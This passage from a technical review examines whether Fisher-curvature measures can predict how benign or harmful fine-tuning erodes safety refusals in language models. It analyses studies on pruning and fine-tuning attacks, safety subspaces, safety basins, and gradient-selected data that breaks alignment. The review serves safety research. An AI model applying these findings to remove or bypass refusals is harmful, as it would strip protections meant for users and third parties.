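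Liu and Chang's fix did worse than ordinary EWC in Wiest's comparison on ImageNet-R, so its large gains may depend on the setup. Either corrected matrix may be a better guide to which weights to protect, but half of ΔᵀFΔ no longer approximates the KL divergence that a forecaster needs, and the result isn't in nats.

### A confident refusal

Safety training aims to make a model refuse harmful requests with high probability, and these estimates shrink as that probability approaches 1. In the simplest case, a model either refuses a request, with probability p, or complies. Let z be the logit of refusing, log(p / (1 − p)). With respect to z, the true Fisher is p(1 − p), and the empirical Fisher, with refusal as the label, is (1 − p)².

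| | Hesitant refusal | Confident refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of refusing, p | 0.9 | 0.999 |
| Logit, z | 2.2 | 6.9 |
| True Fisher | 0.09 | 0.001 |
| Empirical Fisher | 0.01 | 0.000001 |
| Predicted cost of lowering z by 9 | 3.6 nats | 0.04 nats |
| Actual cost | 5.8 nats | 2.2 nats |
| Probability of refusing afterwards | 0.1% | 11% |

As the probability of refusing, p, rises from 0.9 to 0.999, the true Fisher falls about 90-fold and the empirical Fisher 10,000-fold. For small changes, the lower curvature reflects a more robust refusal. Lowering the refusal logit z by 3 leaves the confident refusal (p = 0.999) at 98% and the hesitant one (p = 0.9) at 31%. Lowering z by 9 destroys both. For that drop, the quadratic formula with the true Fisher predicts that the loss on the confident refusal will rise by 0.04 nats, but it actually rises by 2.2. With the empirical Fisher, the formula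 predicts a rise of 0.00004 nats.

Sampling doesn't fully solve the problem. At p = 0.999, nearly all of the true Fisher comes from the one answer in a thousand that complies. A researcher who samples 100 answers has about a 90% chance of seeing only refusals, which gives the empirical value of 0.000001. If one answer complies, the estimate jumps to about 0.01, ten times too high. The method is unbiased, but a single small sample is almost useless. Weighting the two outcomes by their probabilities, as in van de Ven's exact method, gives the right value.

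Even a correct curvature value describes the loss only near the model's current weights. Without the added constant, Wiest's correction would turn the score into the squared change in z, which is 81 for both refusals. A forecaster could compare the change of 9 with the starting logits of 2.2 and 6.9 and conclude that both refusals will fail. This assumes that the logit keeps changing with the weights at its initial rate, which may not hold over a whole fine-tuning run.

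Guo and colleagues found that extra safety training lowered the largest curvatures in the empirical safety Fisher about 100-fold across most layers of Llama, and they describe the result as a flatter, more stable geometry. The example suggests that the drop could instead reflect greater confidence, since raising the probability of the target refusals from 90% to 99% would lower the empirical Fisher by the same factor. The safety-trained models still lost most of their refusals after fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples. Confidence can't explain all of the curvature results, however, because losing confidence should raise the curvature in every layer, but after fine-tuning it rose in the final layers and fell in many of the middle ones.

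### Choosing the safety examples

Guo and colleagues drew their 100 safety prompts from the data used to train the Align-10k model, with the refusals as targets. That model had trained on this data for five passes, so the exact wording was probably easy for it to predict. The released model was not trained on those refusals. Some of the apparent flattening may therefore reflect familiarity with a style of refusal. Prompts from outside the training set would be a fairer test.

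Springer and colleagues used 100 safe completions from BeaverTails, a public safety dataset. The error here is probably in the opposite direction, because the tested models didn't write these completions and a safe completion isn't necessarily a refusal. Where a model would have phrased the answer differently, the gradient is large for reasons that have little to do with safety. Wiest's experiment with flipped labels shows that a few badly fitted examples can easily dominate the matrix.

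A Fisher estimated from 100 gradients has at most 100 directions with any curvature, and every other direction looks perfectly flat. A small sample can also make the curvature look more concentrated than it is. If the 100 gradients were all perpendicular and equally long, the estimate would show 100 equally sharp directions, even if the true curvature was spread thinly over millions. Wiest used 64 examples per language task and 128 per image task, and van de Ven found that 500 examples worked almost as well as the full training set, but a penalty with a tunable strength can work with a rougher estimate than a forecast can.

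Estimates also vary from sample to sample. Guo and colleagues repeated the estimate with five random seeds and reported 95% confidence intervals for the change in curvature in each layer. These intervals account for noise in the estimate, but fine-tuning again with another seed could move the weights differently and change the curvature by a different amount.

Comparing behaviors makes the shortage of examples worse because each behavior needs its own Fisher estimate. Qi and colleagues' benchmark has 30 requests per category, so with one response per request, an estimate for malware or fraud would use 30 gradients. A researcher can sample more responses to the same requests, but a model that refuses almost every time will mostly produce near-copies of the same refusal.

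## Is safety held in a few sharp directions?

If a safety behavior depended on only a few directions in weight space, a forecaster could find them once and then check how far each planned update moves along them. Springer and colleagues build their theory on this assumption. They require the Fisher information matrix for a behavior to have a few directions whose curvature meets some minimum, and all the other directions together to add almost no curvature. This report calls the span of the sharp directions the safety-sensitive subspace. The second requirement is harder to meet, because billions of nearly flat directions can together hold more curvature than a few sharp ones.

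### The spectrum of the safety Fisher

The spectrum of a Fisher matrix is its eigenvalues sorted from largest to smallest. Springer and colleagues computed a spectrum for each weight matrix from their 100 safe BeaverTails completions. The eigenvalues fell steeply, and the curves looked similar across layers. The researchers take this as confirmation of their assumption.

The confirmation is only partial, because a sample of 100 gradients can't show whether the remaining directions together contribute little. Springer and colleagues also note that steep spectra are common in neural networks, so showing that safety is unusual requires comparing it with another ability.

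Guo and colleagues made that comparison on the released Llama model. They computed one empirical Fisher from 100 harmful prompts with refusals as the targets, and another from 100 science questions in the SciQ dataset with the correct answers as the targets. For each, they calculated how much of the sum of the 64 largest eigenvalues came from the largest one and how much came from the largest five.

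| Layer | Safety, top direction | Science, top direction | Safety, top five | Science, top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 0.626 | 0.143 | 0.756 | 0.397 |
| 30 | 0.718 | 0.223 | 0.846 | 0.473 |
| 31 (last) | 0.431 | 0.185 | 0.555 | 0.365 |
| All layers | 0.491 | 0.271 | 0.657 | 0.516 |

A single direction holds about half of the measured curvature for safety and about a quarter for science. This difference is largest just before the end of the network, and in the last layer the safety figure is below the average for all layers. The difference also narrows quickly as more directions are counted. Guo and colleagues found 8 eigenvalues above a fixed cutoff for safety and 11 for science, so both abilities look concentrated, and safety somewhat more so.

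Some of the difference may come from how uniform the answers are rather than from safety. Refusals tend to open with the same few phrases, while answers to science questions vary. Similar target texts produce similar gradients, which concentrate curvature in one direction. If 100 gradients had equal lengths and every pair had a cosine similarity of 0.5, one direction would hold just over half of the total curvature. A fairer comparison would use a harmless task with equally uniform answers, such as telling every user that the office is closed.

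### Removing 3% of the weights

The idea that safety occupies a small part of a model predates these spectra. In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) looked for weights in Llama-2 chat models that matter for refusing and for little else. They scored every weight twice, once on harmful requests paired with refusals and once on ordinary instructions from Alpaca. They then zeroed the weights that ranked high for the refusals but not for the ordinary instructions.

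Wei and colleagues raised the attack success rate from 0 to over 90% by removing about 3% of the weights, while average accuracy on six standard language tests fell only mildly. Removing about 2.5% of the directions within each weight matrix, instead of single weights, had a similar effect.

One of their scores is close to a curvature measure. It multiplies a weight by the gradient of the loss with respect to that weight and averages the absolute value over the examples. If the product were squared before averaging, the result would be the squared weight times its diagonal empirical Fisher value, which is twice the loss increase that the quadratic formula predicts for setting that weight to zero.

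However, 3% of a model with seven billion weights is about 200 million weights, which is more than a few directions. Wei and colleagues also searched for weights whose removal would spare ordinary abilities, which partly explains why accuracy fell only mildly. Their result shows that someone can delete refusal and keep most other abilities, but fine-tuning may damage refusal through different weights, since zeroing a weight usually changes it far more than a short training run does.

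### Can safety be separated from other abilities?

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested whether any set of directions is specific to safety in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*. The workshop version was titled *Safety Subspaces are Not Distinct*, and adding "Linearly" limits the claim to linear subspaces.

Ponkshe and colleagues subtracted the weights of a base model, which has had no safety training, from those of its released chat version. They then used a singular value decomposition of each difference matrix to rank directions by how much of the change each accounted for. If safety had its own subspace, the top directions would be a natural place to look. Because the released models had learned much besides safety, they repeated the analysis with base models that they had trained only on safe BeaverTails answers.

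In the first test, they fine-tuned five released models on 20,000 math problems and, separately, on 4,000 harmful examples (adversarial fine-tuning). They kept only the part of each update that lay in the top directions. For comparison, they did the same with random directions. GPT-4o mini scored harmfulness from 1 to 5. The table shows the results for three of the models with half of the directions kept.

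| Model and measure | Before | Whole update | Top half | Random half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B, math accuracy | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| Llama-2 7B, harmfulness | 1.74 | 3.41 | 2.61 | 2.15 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, math accuracy | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, harmfulness | 1.30 | 2.12 | 1.66 | 1.48 |
| Llama-3.2 1B, math accuracy | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Llama-3.2 1B, harmfulness | 2.80 | 4.07 | 3.51 | 3.34 |

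The top directions contained no more of either update's squared length than random directions did, but movement along them had more effect, making the math-trained models better at math and the harm-trained models more harmful. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that these directions strongly affect model behavior in general and have no special connection to safety.

Their results are consistent with a partial connection. In Llama-2 7B, the top half of the directions preserved 52% of the rise in harmfulness and 60% of the gain in math, while a random half preserved 25% and 50%. The top half's advantage was therefore larger for harmfulness than for math in that model, though the math differences are barely larger than the rounding.

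The top few directions, however, carried very little of the harm. When Ponkshe and colleagues kept only the top 1% of the update's directions, Llama-2 7B's harmfulness score rose from 1.74 to 1.81, while the whole update raised it to 3.41.

In the second test, Ponkshe and colleagues tried to remove the harm from an update. They trained the models on math problems mixed with 20% harmful examples, then removed the part of the update in the top directions. Harmfulness fell about as fast as when they removed random directions, and math accuracy fell faster. A separate safety subspace would have let them reduce harmfulness while keeping most of the math accuracy.

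They also measured how much the main directions of different updates overlapped. Safety training increases refusal and harmful fine-tuning reduces it, so a shared safety subspace should make their updates overlap. All pairs of updates overlapped more than chance would predict, but the safety and harmful pair did not have the largest overlap in any layer of any model. In the released models, the math and harmful updates overlapped most, which may be partly because those two runs had the same starting point and training settings.

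The results held when the team trained a small Llama model for safety with direct preference optimization, and when they projected one layer at a time. The model's internal activations were consistent with this, since activations from two sets of harmful prompts didn't always overlap more with each other than with activations from math prompts.

None of these tests used curvature. The decomposition ranks directions by how far training moved the weights, and training can move them far along a flat direction. A Fisher-based subspace could still be specific to safety, although the study's results are a reason to doubt it.

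If refusal and math share their sharp directions, an update along those directions should still damage refusal, and the overlap score can still detect it. But predicting whether a run will erase refusals and spare math requires the two Fisher matrices to have different sharp directions. The spectra that Guo and colleagues compared don't show whether the directions differ, because two matrices can have differently shaped spectra and the same sharpest direction.

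*Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (2026) compares four methods of locating the parts of a model responsible for safety and finds that different safety datasets produce fragmented regions whose overlap doesn't stabilize. If Fisher directions behave the same way, a subspace estimated from 100 prompts partly reflects the choice of prompts.

### The safety basin

In 2024, Peng and colleagues introduced the term "safety basin" for the region around a chat model's original weights where random changes barely affect its refusal of harmful requests. Outside that region, refusals drop sharply. General ability, measured by exam questions in math, history and policy, was by contrast highest at the original weights and declined gradually with distance from them.

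A quadratic can't represent a flat floor with an abrupt edge, because it either stays at zero everywhere or starts to rise at the center. A quadratic fitted to the floor would therefore predict no loss at any distance. Some of the abruptness may come from measuring safety by counting refusals, but any remaining abruptness limits how far a forecaster can extrapolate from curvature.

The flat floor itself is no evidence against a few sharp directions, because random steps hardly move along them.

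Peng and colleagues measured the basin with a score called VISAGE, which averages the safety margin (100 minus the attack success rate) over random changes to the weights of up to half of each layer's size. Llama-2-7B-chat scored 85.3 and Vicuna-7B scored 73.3. After adversarial fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, Llama was slightly safer, with an attack success rate of 85.2% compared with Vicuna's 89.2%. This is weak evidence that VISAGE predicts safety after fine-tuning, because it covers only two models and both lost most of their refusals.

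The basin also depends on the prompt. One version of Mistral-7B scored 74.1 with its default system prompt (the standing instructions placed before a user's message) and 20.8 without it, with the same weights. A Fisher estimated with one system prompt may therefore be a poor guide to a model that runs with another. An older Vicuna model, tested without its system prompt, became safer when the experimenters changed its weights slightly. That model was evidently not at a minimum of harmfulness, so the slope term that the Fisher formula omits would matter for it.

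*AsFT* describes a narrow basin around the line of safety training, and *LoX* (2025) also finds that the safe region is much narrower in some directions than in others. *LoX* maps the attack success rate over a plane defined by the direction of safety training and the average direction of later fine-tuning. The safety-trained model sits in a narrow valley on this map, and benign fine-tuning can move it out. Pushing the model further along the safety direction before fine-tuning moved it to a flat zone, where the same fine-tuning left it safe.

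A few sharp directions would produce a region that is wide in random directions and narrow in the direction of fine-tuning. The basin in these maps therefore fits the curvature account better than the one in the original experiments did. But the maps cover only two dimensions and count unsafe answers, so they don't show how many sharp directions there are.

Bach and colleagues measured the basin again after benign fine-tuning. When they trained Qwen2.5-7B on 3,000 random Dolly examples, its VISAGE score fell from 78.5 to 57.0 and its attack success rate rose from 2.1% to 12.7%. With the 3,000 examples that had the largest gradients, the score fell to 48.8 and the attack success rate rose to 18.4%. Examples with mid-sized gradients lowered the score least, to 65.5. Part of each fall reflects the higher attack success rate of the fine-tuned model itself, but the 21.5-point drop with random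 examples is about twice the 10.6-point rise in that rate. The safe region around the fine-tuned model was therefore also smaller, either because the model had moved toward an edge of the basin or because the basin had shrunk.

### Flatter after safety training, sharper after fine-tuning

Guo and colleagues estimate that the top safety eigenvalues fell about a hundredfold after extra safety training, and that the last layer's value then rose 11.2-fold after benign fine-tuning. For comparison, they trained a copy of Llama on science questions, fine-tuned it on 100 Alpaca examples as well, and measured its curvature on science. The last layer's value rose only about 1.2-fold, and accuracy fell from 90.9% to 77.4%. They conclude that benign fine-tuning selectively sharpens the late part of the network that turns a recognized harmful request into a refusal.

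The hundredfold drop in curvature is hard to reconcile with what happened to the refusals. For the same update, the quadratic formula predicts a hundredth of the damage, but the model with the extra safety training ended up only moderately safer than the released one. Either the update moved about ten times as far along the sharp directions, which would offset the lower curvature, or the measured curvature wasn't a good guide to how the refusals would hold up over a whole run.

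Part of both changes may be an artifact, because the empirical Fisher shrinks as refusals become more confident. This is an inference from the method, and Guo and colleagues interpret the changes as real geometry. Greater confidence could account for the whole hundredfold drop, and a smaller change in confidence could account for the later rise. In a simplified model with only two outcomes, refusing and complying, the estimate rises 11.2-fold when the probability of complying grows only about 3.3-fold, for example from 1% to 3.3%. If the probability of refusal on these prompts had fallen from 99% to 50%, the estimate would have risen 2,500-fold. The fine-tuned model may still have favored refusal on most of the 100 prompts, which came from its own safety training data, while failing on the unfamiliar requests in the benchmark.

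The comparison with science has a related weakness. The science model already got 9.1% of its questions wrong before the Alpaca training, and badly fitted examples like these tend to dominate an empirical Fisher. Its error rate then rose 2.5-fold, to 22.6%. The safety model started with almost no errors on its target refusals, so a small absolute increase could multiply its Fisher estimate many times. The two figures, 11.2 and 1.2, would probably differ somewhat even if fine-tuning had disturbed both abilities equally.

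Shrinkage alone doesn't explain the pattern across layers, and Guo and colleagues also trace the loss of refusal to the last layer by swapping activations between models. The evidence is therefore stronger for where the change occurs than for how large it is. Estimating the true Fisher information for the first word of each answer, before and after fine-tuning, would show how much of the measured change is real.

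Even if all of the sharpening is real, it can't be used as a forecast, because Guo and colleagues measured it after the refusals had already failed. Someone making a prediction beforehand would have seen only the hundredfold drop and expected the extra safety training to make refusals far more durable than it did.

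## Why does harmless fine-tuning reach the sharp directions?

Moderate random changes to the weights leave refusals intact, but benign fine-tuning often destroys them, so something in fine-tuning must push the weights toward the sharp directions. One explanation is that the gradients of any new task overlap with those directions from the first step. Another is that training on some harmless examples makes the model less likely to refuse. Springer and colleagues propose that training can start in a harmless direction and then curve into a harmful one.

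A forecaster needs to know whether overlap, conflict or a curving path causes fine-tuning to reach the sharp directions. Only overlap and conflict show up in the gradients at the safety-trained model, before any fine-tuning.

### Overlap from the first step

Peng and colleagues (2025) measured the overlap in image classifiers. They trained a network on one task, computed the Hessian of that task's loss, and then took one training step on a new task. For each eigenvector of the Hessian, they squared the cosine of its angle with the step, which gives the share of the step's squared length in that direction. Nearly 10% of the squared length was in the sharpest 0.06% of directions, more than 150 times the share expected of a random step.

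Peng and colleagues used three pairs of tasks to check whether similar data caused the overlap. In the first, the network learned ten classes of small photographs and then ten others. In the second, it learned handwritten digits and then the same digits with their input vectors randomly rotated, after preprocessing had removed the correlations between pixels. In the third, it learned photographs and then the sentiment of written sentences. The overlap appeared in all three, so a resemblance between the tasks can't fully explain it. Peng and colleagues conclude that the weights must be responsible, since the network carries them over from the old task to the new one.

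Their explanation is easiest to follow in a deep linear network, where each layer only multiplies its input by a matrix. Training on the old task, with the usual penalty on large weights, leaves each matrix with a few strong directions and almost nothing in the others. For a new example, the layers before a given matrix pass on only the part of the input that lies in their strong directions. During backpropagation, the later layers pass on only the part of the error signal that lies in their own strong directions. The gradient for that matrix combines these two filtered signals, so it lies in a small set of directions almost regardless of the new data.

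A change to a weight matrix can affect the output only if earlier layers send a signal through the changed part and later layers pass the result on. This limits both the gradients from new fine-tuning and the directions to which the old task's loss is sensitive, so the two lie in the same small part of weight space.

For these linear networks, Peng and colleagues derive a lower bound on the alignment factor, which is 1 for a random step. Up to constants,

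alignment factor ≥ n / (2mr),

where n is the number of weights, m is the number of inputs and r is roughly the number of strong directions that the old task left behind. With a single layer there are no other layers to filter the signals, r equals m, and the bound is only ½. With two layers, 784 inputs and ten equally strong directions, it is about 78. Their experiments showed the same jump between one layer and two.

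An experiment that reduced the alignment supports the causal claim. Some continual-learning methods remove the part of each update that acts on the old task's inputs, which reduced the alignment factor from around a thousand to around a hundred. Peng and colleagues then filtered the backward signals as well, which cut the average loss of accuracy on earlier tasks from 8.4 points to 1.4 in one test with ten successive tasks. The alignment factor fell further, but the updates did not get shorter and the total curvature did not fall, so the lower alignment is the likely reason for the improvement.

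The alignment stayed high throughout the 80 updates the study tracked. It rose at first, except when the new task was text. Peng and colleagues conjecture that the early rise works like power iteration, in which repeated multiplication by a matrix makes its sharpest direction dominate. They expect the alignment to fall later, as the network learns new features and its weights use more directions.

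Indirect evidence suggests similar alignment in language models. Guo and colleagues' fine-tuning run destroyed most of Qwen's refusals, yet it probably moved the weights at most an eighth as far as random noise that left a similar model's safety unchanged. Predicted damage grows with the square of that distance, so the quadratic formula would need an alignment factor of at least 64 to predict even as much damage from the fine-tuning as from the noise. The classifiers' factor of about a thousand would be more than enough.

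The theory doesn't transfer so easily to language models, because it covers only the first step, in linear networks, for a new task made by rotating the old one. In a language model, the directions that a layer passes on depend on the input, so they may differ partly between a request for a recipe and a request for malware. The 0.06% figure also means something different at that scale, since 0.06% of the directions in a model with eight billion weights would be nearly five million.

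The mechanism should also put at risk every ability the model learned earlier, so it can't by itself explain why refusals collapsed in Guo and colleagues' experiments while exam scores fell much less. Safety curvature may be more concentrated, or a smaller change may be enough to turn a refusal into compliance.

### Examples that pull against refusal

Two training examples conflict if a step that improves the model on one makes it worse on the other. To first order, this happens when the dot product of their gradients is negative. But if researchers measure safety loss as divergence from the safety-trained model, the gradient of that loss is zero at that model, so no example can conflict with it to first order. Researchers therefore often use the gradient from training on harmful answers instead. By this measure, a harmless example conflicts with safety if learning it also makes those harmful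 answers more likely.

Guo and colleagues tested whether removing such examples prevents the collapse. They ranked Alpaca examples by the cosine similarity between each one's gradient and a reference gradient from 100 harmful requests with compliant answers. They fine-tuned the three Llama variants on the 100 examples with the least conflict, then did the same with an existing method for finding outliers in benign data. The table shows the ASR afterwards.

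| Starting model | Least conflict, cosine ranking | Least conflict, outlier method | Random 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, as released | 52.7% | 66.7% | 76.2% |
| Llama, Align-256 | 54.2% | 61.8% | 83.0% |
| Llama, Align-10k | 54.6% | 70.6% | 63.4% |

The ASR was above 52% in all six low-conflict runs, although the two Align models had started at zero. A collapse evidently does not require conflict, at least as these rankings measure it.

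The choice of examples does affect how bad the collapse is. Choosing the least conflicting examples by cosine similarity lowered the ASR by 29 points for Align-256 and by 24 for the released model. Guo and colleagues understate these differences when they write in their introduction that the subsets cause "comparable safety collapse". For Align-10k, the cosine ranking lowered the ASR by only 9 points, and the outlier method raised it by 7. These Align-10k results may be partly noise, since another set of random-sample results in the same paper differs from the ones used here by up to 4 points.

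The examples at the bottom of the ranking may also still conflict, just less than the rest of Alpaca. The ranking compares each example with one reference gradient, calculated at the starting weights, but both the model and its gradients change over the 25 updates. Cosine similarity ignores the size of a gradient, which mattered in Bach and colleagues' experiments.

Low-conflict data can also do harm through curvature. Suppose an update raises the log-probability of refusing one harmful request by 0.5 and lowers it by 0.5 for another. The average change is zero, so a conflict score based on the average gradient would also be zero. The overlap score averages the squares of the changes, which gives 0.25. The model may now comply with the second request, even though it has become more likely to refuse the first.

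Conflict alone can still cause damage. In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models to give ordinary helpful answers to harmless requests that the models had initially refused. This training conflicted with the models' existing refusals, and it weakened refusal of harmful requests far more than ordinary benign data did.

However, how often a model initially refused the training requests poorly predicted the damage. Across nine datasets, the rank correlation between that refusal rate and later compliance with harmful requests was only 0.10. Sometimes the model learned a narrow exception that fit the new data and kept most of its other refusals. Forecasting the damage therefore requires knowing how widely the change will spread, as well as whether the data oppose refusal. Wang and colleagues found out how widely it spread only by training the models.

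### A path that bends

Springer and colleagues argue that fine-tuning can reach the sharp directions even when its first step avoids them, because the gradient changes as the weights move, and that change can point toward the sharp directions. Such a run looks safe if you check only the starting gradient.

In this argument, g is the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the safety-trained model and H is the Hessian of that same loss. F is still the safety Fisher, and P keeps only the part of a vector that lies in the safety-sensitive subspace. Springer and colleagues study gradient flow, an idealized version of training with infinitely small steps. After a short time t, which corresponds to the sum of the learning rates so far, the weight change is

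Δ = −t g + (t²/2) H g + a remainder of order t³.

The first term is a straight line downhill. The second is the bend, because H g describes how the gradient changes as the model moves along it. The Alignment Instability Condition has three parts:

- **Low-rank sensitivity.** The sharpest d directions of F each have a curvature of at least λ, and all the others together add up to at most a small number ε.
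- **Initial orthogonality.** The part of g in the safety-sensitive subspace, P g, has a length of at most ε.
- **Curvature coupling.** The bend points into that subspace, so that F^½ P H g has a length of at least γ.

Springer and colleagues claim that the safety loss then grows at least as fast as the fourth power of training time. The weights drift into the sharp directions in proportion to the square of training time, and the loss grows with the square of that drift.

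A model with two weights shows how this works. Let x be a flat direction and y a sharp one with curvature λ, so that the safety loss is λy²/2. The model starts at x = y = 0, and its fine-tuning loss is

−x + cxy.

At the start, the slope is −1 along x and zero along y, so training begins by increasing x alone. As x grows, the slope along y becomes cx and pushes y downward. After a short time x ≈ t and y ≈ −ct²/2, and the safety loss is approximately

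λc²t⁴/8.

Doubling the training time multiplies the loss by 16. If the gradient had pointed partly along y from the start, y would have grown in proportion to t, and doubling the time would have multiplied the loss by only 4. The table compares the two cases for λ = 100 and c = 1. The last column shows the second case, with no bend and a constant slope of 0.1 along y.

| Time | Change in y from the bend | Safety loss from the bend | Safety loss from a constant slope of 0.1 |
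|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.005 | 0.00125 nats | 0.005 nats |
| 0.2 | −0.02 | 0.02 nats | 0.02 nats |
| 0.4 | −0.08 | 0.32 nats | 0.08 nats |

The bend does less damage at first and more later. This is also why Springer and colleagues object to defenses that remove the harmful part of the gradient only once, at the start of training. In the example, the gradient has no harmful part then, so the defense would have to recalculate what to remove as training went on.

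They also argue that the fourth-power growth explains why refusals seem to collapse suddenly. It could contribute, but the threshold between refusing and complying may be enough to explain the apparent suddenness.

### A gap in the proof

The proof of fourth-power growth joins two results. One states that the safety loss is at least half the squared Fisher length of the movement into the sharp directions, minus an error of order ‖Δ‖³, the cube of the distance moved. The other states that the movement into those directions has a Fisher length of about γt²/2. Together they give

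safety loss ≥ γ²t⁴/8 − Ct³,

for some constant C, because the distance moved is roughly proportional to t. Springer and colleagues then drop the last term and conclude that the loss grows at least as fast as t⁴.

That step isn't valid. When t is small, t³ is larger than t⁴, so the error can be larger than the quantity it is supposed to correct. If γ and C are both 1, the right-hand side is negative until t reaches 8, far outside the short times the theorem covers. The safety loss can't be negative, so a lower bound below zero adds no information.

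The problem is more than a missing line, because the conclusion can be false even when all three parts of the condition hold. Take the same two weights and the same fine-tuning loss, but suppose that refusal depends on y + cx²/2 instead of y alone. The safety loss is then

λ(y + cx²/2)²/2.

At the starting point, this loss has the same Fisher matrix as before, with curvature λ along y and none along x. The initial gradient and the bend are also unchanged. But when x ≈ t and y ≈ −ct²/2, the two terms in the parentheses nearly cancel, so the safety loss grows only as λc⁶t⁸/128. With λ = 100, c = 1 and t = 0.2, the loss is about 0.000002 nats, one ten-thousandth of the 0.02 nats in the table.

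The path curves away from its initial direction, and the valley floor curves with it.

Springer and colleagues partly allow for this in an appendix by letting the sharp directions rotate as the weights move. The rotation adds a term also proportional to t², so their result holds only if the coupling γ exceeds a constant that measures the rotation. They call the correction minor, but a term of the same order can cancel the bend completely, and their requirement fails in the curved-valley example. The appendix also keeps the t³ error, so it doesn't repair the proof.

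Two further assumptions would close the gap. The initial gradient would need a Fisher length of exactly zero, meaning that gᵀFg = 0. A step along g would then leave every response's probability unchanged to first order. The probabilities would change only in proportion to t², and since the KL divergence depends on the square of those changes, the t³ term would disappear. The safety loss would be

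(t⁴/8) × E[ (sᵀHg + gᵀSg)² ],

plus terms of order t⁵. Here s is the gradient of the log-probability of a sampled response and S is its matrix of second derivatives. The first part, sᵀHg, is the effect of the bend. The second, gᵀSg, comes from the curvature of the log-probabilities along the original straight line. The other assumption is that these two parts do not cancel for every response. With both assumptions, the loss really does grow as t⁴.

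Near-orthogonality isn't enough to give that growth rate. If gᵀFg is slightly above zero, the safety loss starts out growing as t², so the damage begins sooner, and the effect of the bend dominates only later, if at all. This gap in the argument undermines the claimed growth law and the claim that damage is inevitable, but it doesn't show that benign fine-tuning is safe.

The published corollary also has one factor of λ too many. The coupling γ already includes the sharp curvature, and the proof in the appendix gives γ²t⁴.

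A later abstract, probably a revision of the one for *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, describes the result more cautiously. The original called fragility "an intrinsic geometric property of gradient descent", while the later one presents the three properties as "sufficient to guarantee degradation" and claims a "quartic onset", meaning growth that begins as the fourth power of time. The listing site papers.cool shows the later abstract under the title *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* by Turbal, Metevier and colleagues (2026), but that paper has its own abstract on another subject. All four of its listed authors also worked on *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, so the site has probably attached the revised abstract to the wrong title.

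This better describes a theorem that depends on conditions. But if the three properties are the same as before, the curved valley shows they aren't sufficient, and we can't tell from an abstract whether a revised proof adds the missing assumptions.

### Which explanation fits language models?

The evidence for initial overlap conflicts with the assumption of initial orthogonality. Peng and colleagues found about 10% of the first step's squared length in the sharpest directions, so the component in those directions was about 32% as long as the full step. If fine-tuning a language model starts with anywhere near that much overlap, the orthogonality condition fails and the damage should initially grow as t². Springer and colleagues discuss this case, but they associate it with tasks that directly change safety-relevant behavior. In the classifiers, the overlap appeared even between photographs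 and text.

Measuring how quickly the safety loss grows early in fine-tuning would help distinguish the two accounts. A researcher could save the model after each of the first few updates and calculate its KL divergence from the safety-trained model on harmful requests. If the divergence grew by a factor of about 4 when the training time doubled, that would point to initial overlap, while a factor of about 16 would point to a bend. Springer and colleagues' experiments can't distinguish the two because they compare only finished runs.

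The test needs a constant learning rate. Many training runs begin with a warm-up, in which the learning rate rises steadily from zero, so the sum of the learning rates grows as the square of the number of updates. Damage proportional to t² would then grow as the fourth power of the number of updates, so ordinary overlap would look like a bend.

Researchers can also measure the coupling before training. The condition uses only the product Hg, which software can calculate without forming the full Hessian H. Springer and colleagues call the necessary second-order analysis computationally prohibitive, but that applies to the full Hessian, not to this product. The dot products of Hg with the gradient of each safety example give the Fisher length of Hg. If that length is small compared with the Fisher length of g, the bend can't matter much early in training.

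Adam, the usual optimizer, can move the weights in a sharp direction even when the gradient is perpendicular to it. Gradient flow follows the gradient exactly, but Adam rescales each weight's gradient separately, and its first step moves every weight by about the same amount. Suppose the gradient is (1, 0.01) and the sharp direction is (0.01, −1). These are perpendicular, so the first step of plain gradient descent wouldn't move the weights in the sharp direction. Adam's first step is proportional to (1, 1), up to sign, and about half of its squared length lies in the sharp direction. A check for initial overlap in a planned run should therefore use the optimizer's actual first update rather than the gradient.

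## How well have curvature scores predicted which fine-tuning runs do damage?

A developer can forecast safety damage before, during or after a fine-tuning run. Before training, the developer has only the safety-trained model and the new data, and a good forecast would let them change the data or drop the plan. During training, they can check the partly finished update for signs of damage and stop early. After training, they can rank models by a risk score computed from the finished update, but by then they could also send each model a few hundred harmful requests and read the answers.

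A score computed from the finished update therefore has limited practical use, but it provides the easiest test of the theory because the change in the weights is already known. If curvature can't rank runs by damage using the actual update, it is unlikely to do so using a predicted one.

### Scores from the finished update

Springer and colleagues tested their overlap score by training Qwen3-1.7B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on seven datasets, with full fine-tuning and with LoRA. They computed the score for every weight matrix from the update and the safety Fisher, both projected to 4,096 dimensions, and averaged the scores within each block of the network. To measure the damage, they gave each model 520 harmful requests from the AdvBench benchmark and had Gemini 2.5 Flash rate the harmfulness of the answers from 1 to 5.

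| Fine-tuning data | Qwen, full | Llama, full | Qwen, LoRA | Llama, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.24 | 1.11 |
| SamSum (dialogue summaries) | 2.15 | 1.77 | 2.07 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca, 100 random examples | 2.92 | 1.76 | 2.68 | 1.31 |
| GSM8K, 100 school math problems | 3.42 | 1.38 | 3.63 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca Top 100 | 3.68 | 3.70 | 3.15 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.82 | 3.94 | 4.71 |
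| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.65 | 3.92 | 2.46 |
| Pure Bad (harmful requests, compliant answers) | 3.98 | 4.51 | 4.55 | 4.89 |

Under full fine-tuning, the financial and medical advice had overlap scores similar to Pure Bad's, while SamSum, GSM8K and the random Alpaca examples scored much lower. The exception was Alpaca Top 100, a set of harmless examples that an earlier team had used gradient matching to pick as likely to break the safety of Llama-2-7B-Chat. Fine-tuning on this set broke the safety of both models, but its overlap score wasn't clearly different from those of the benign sets.

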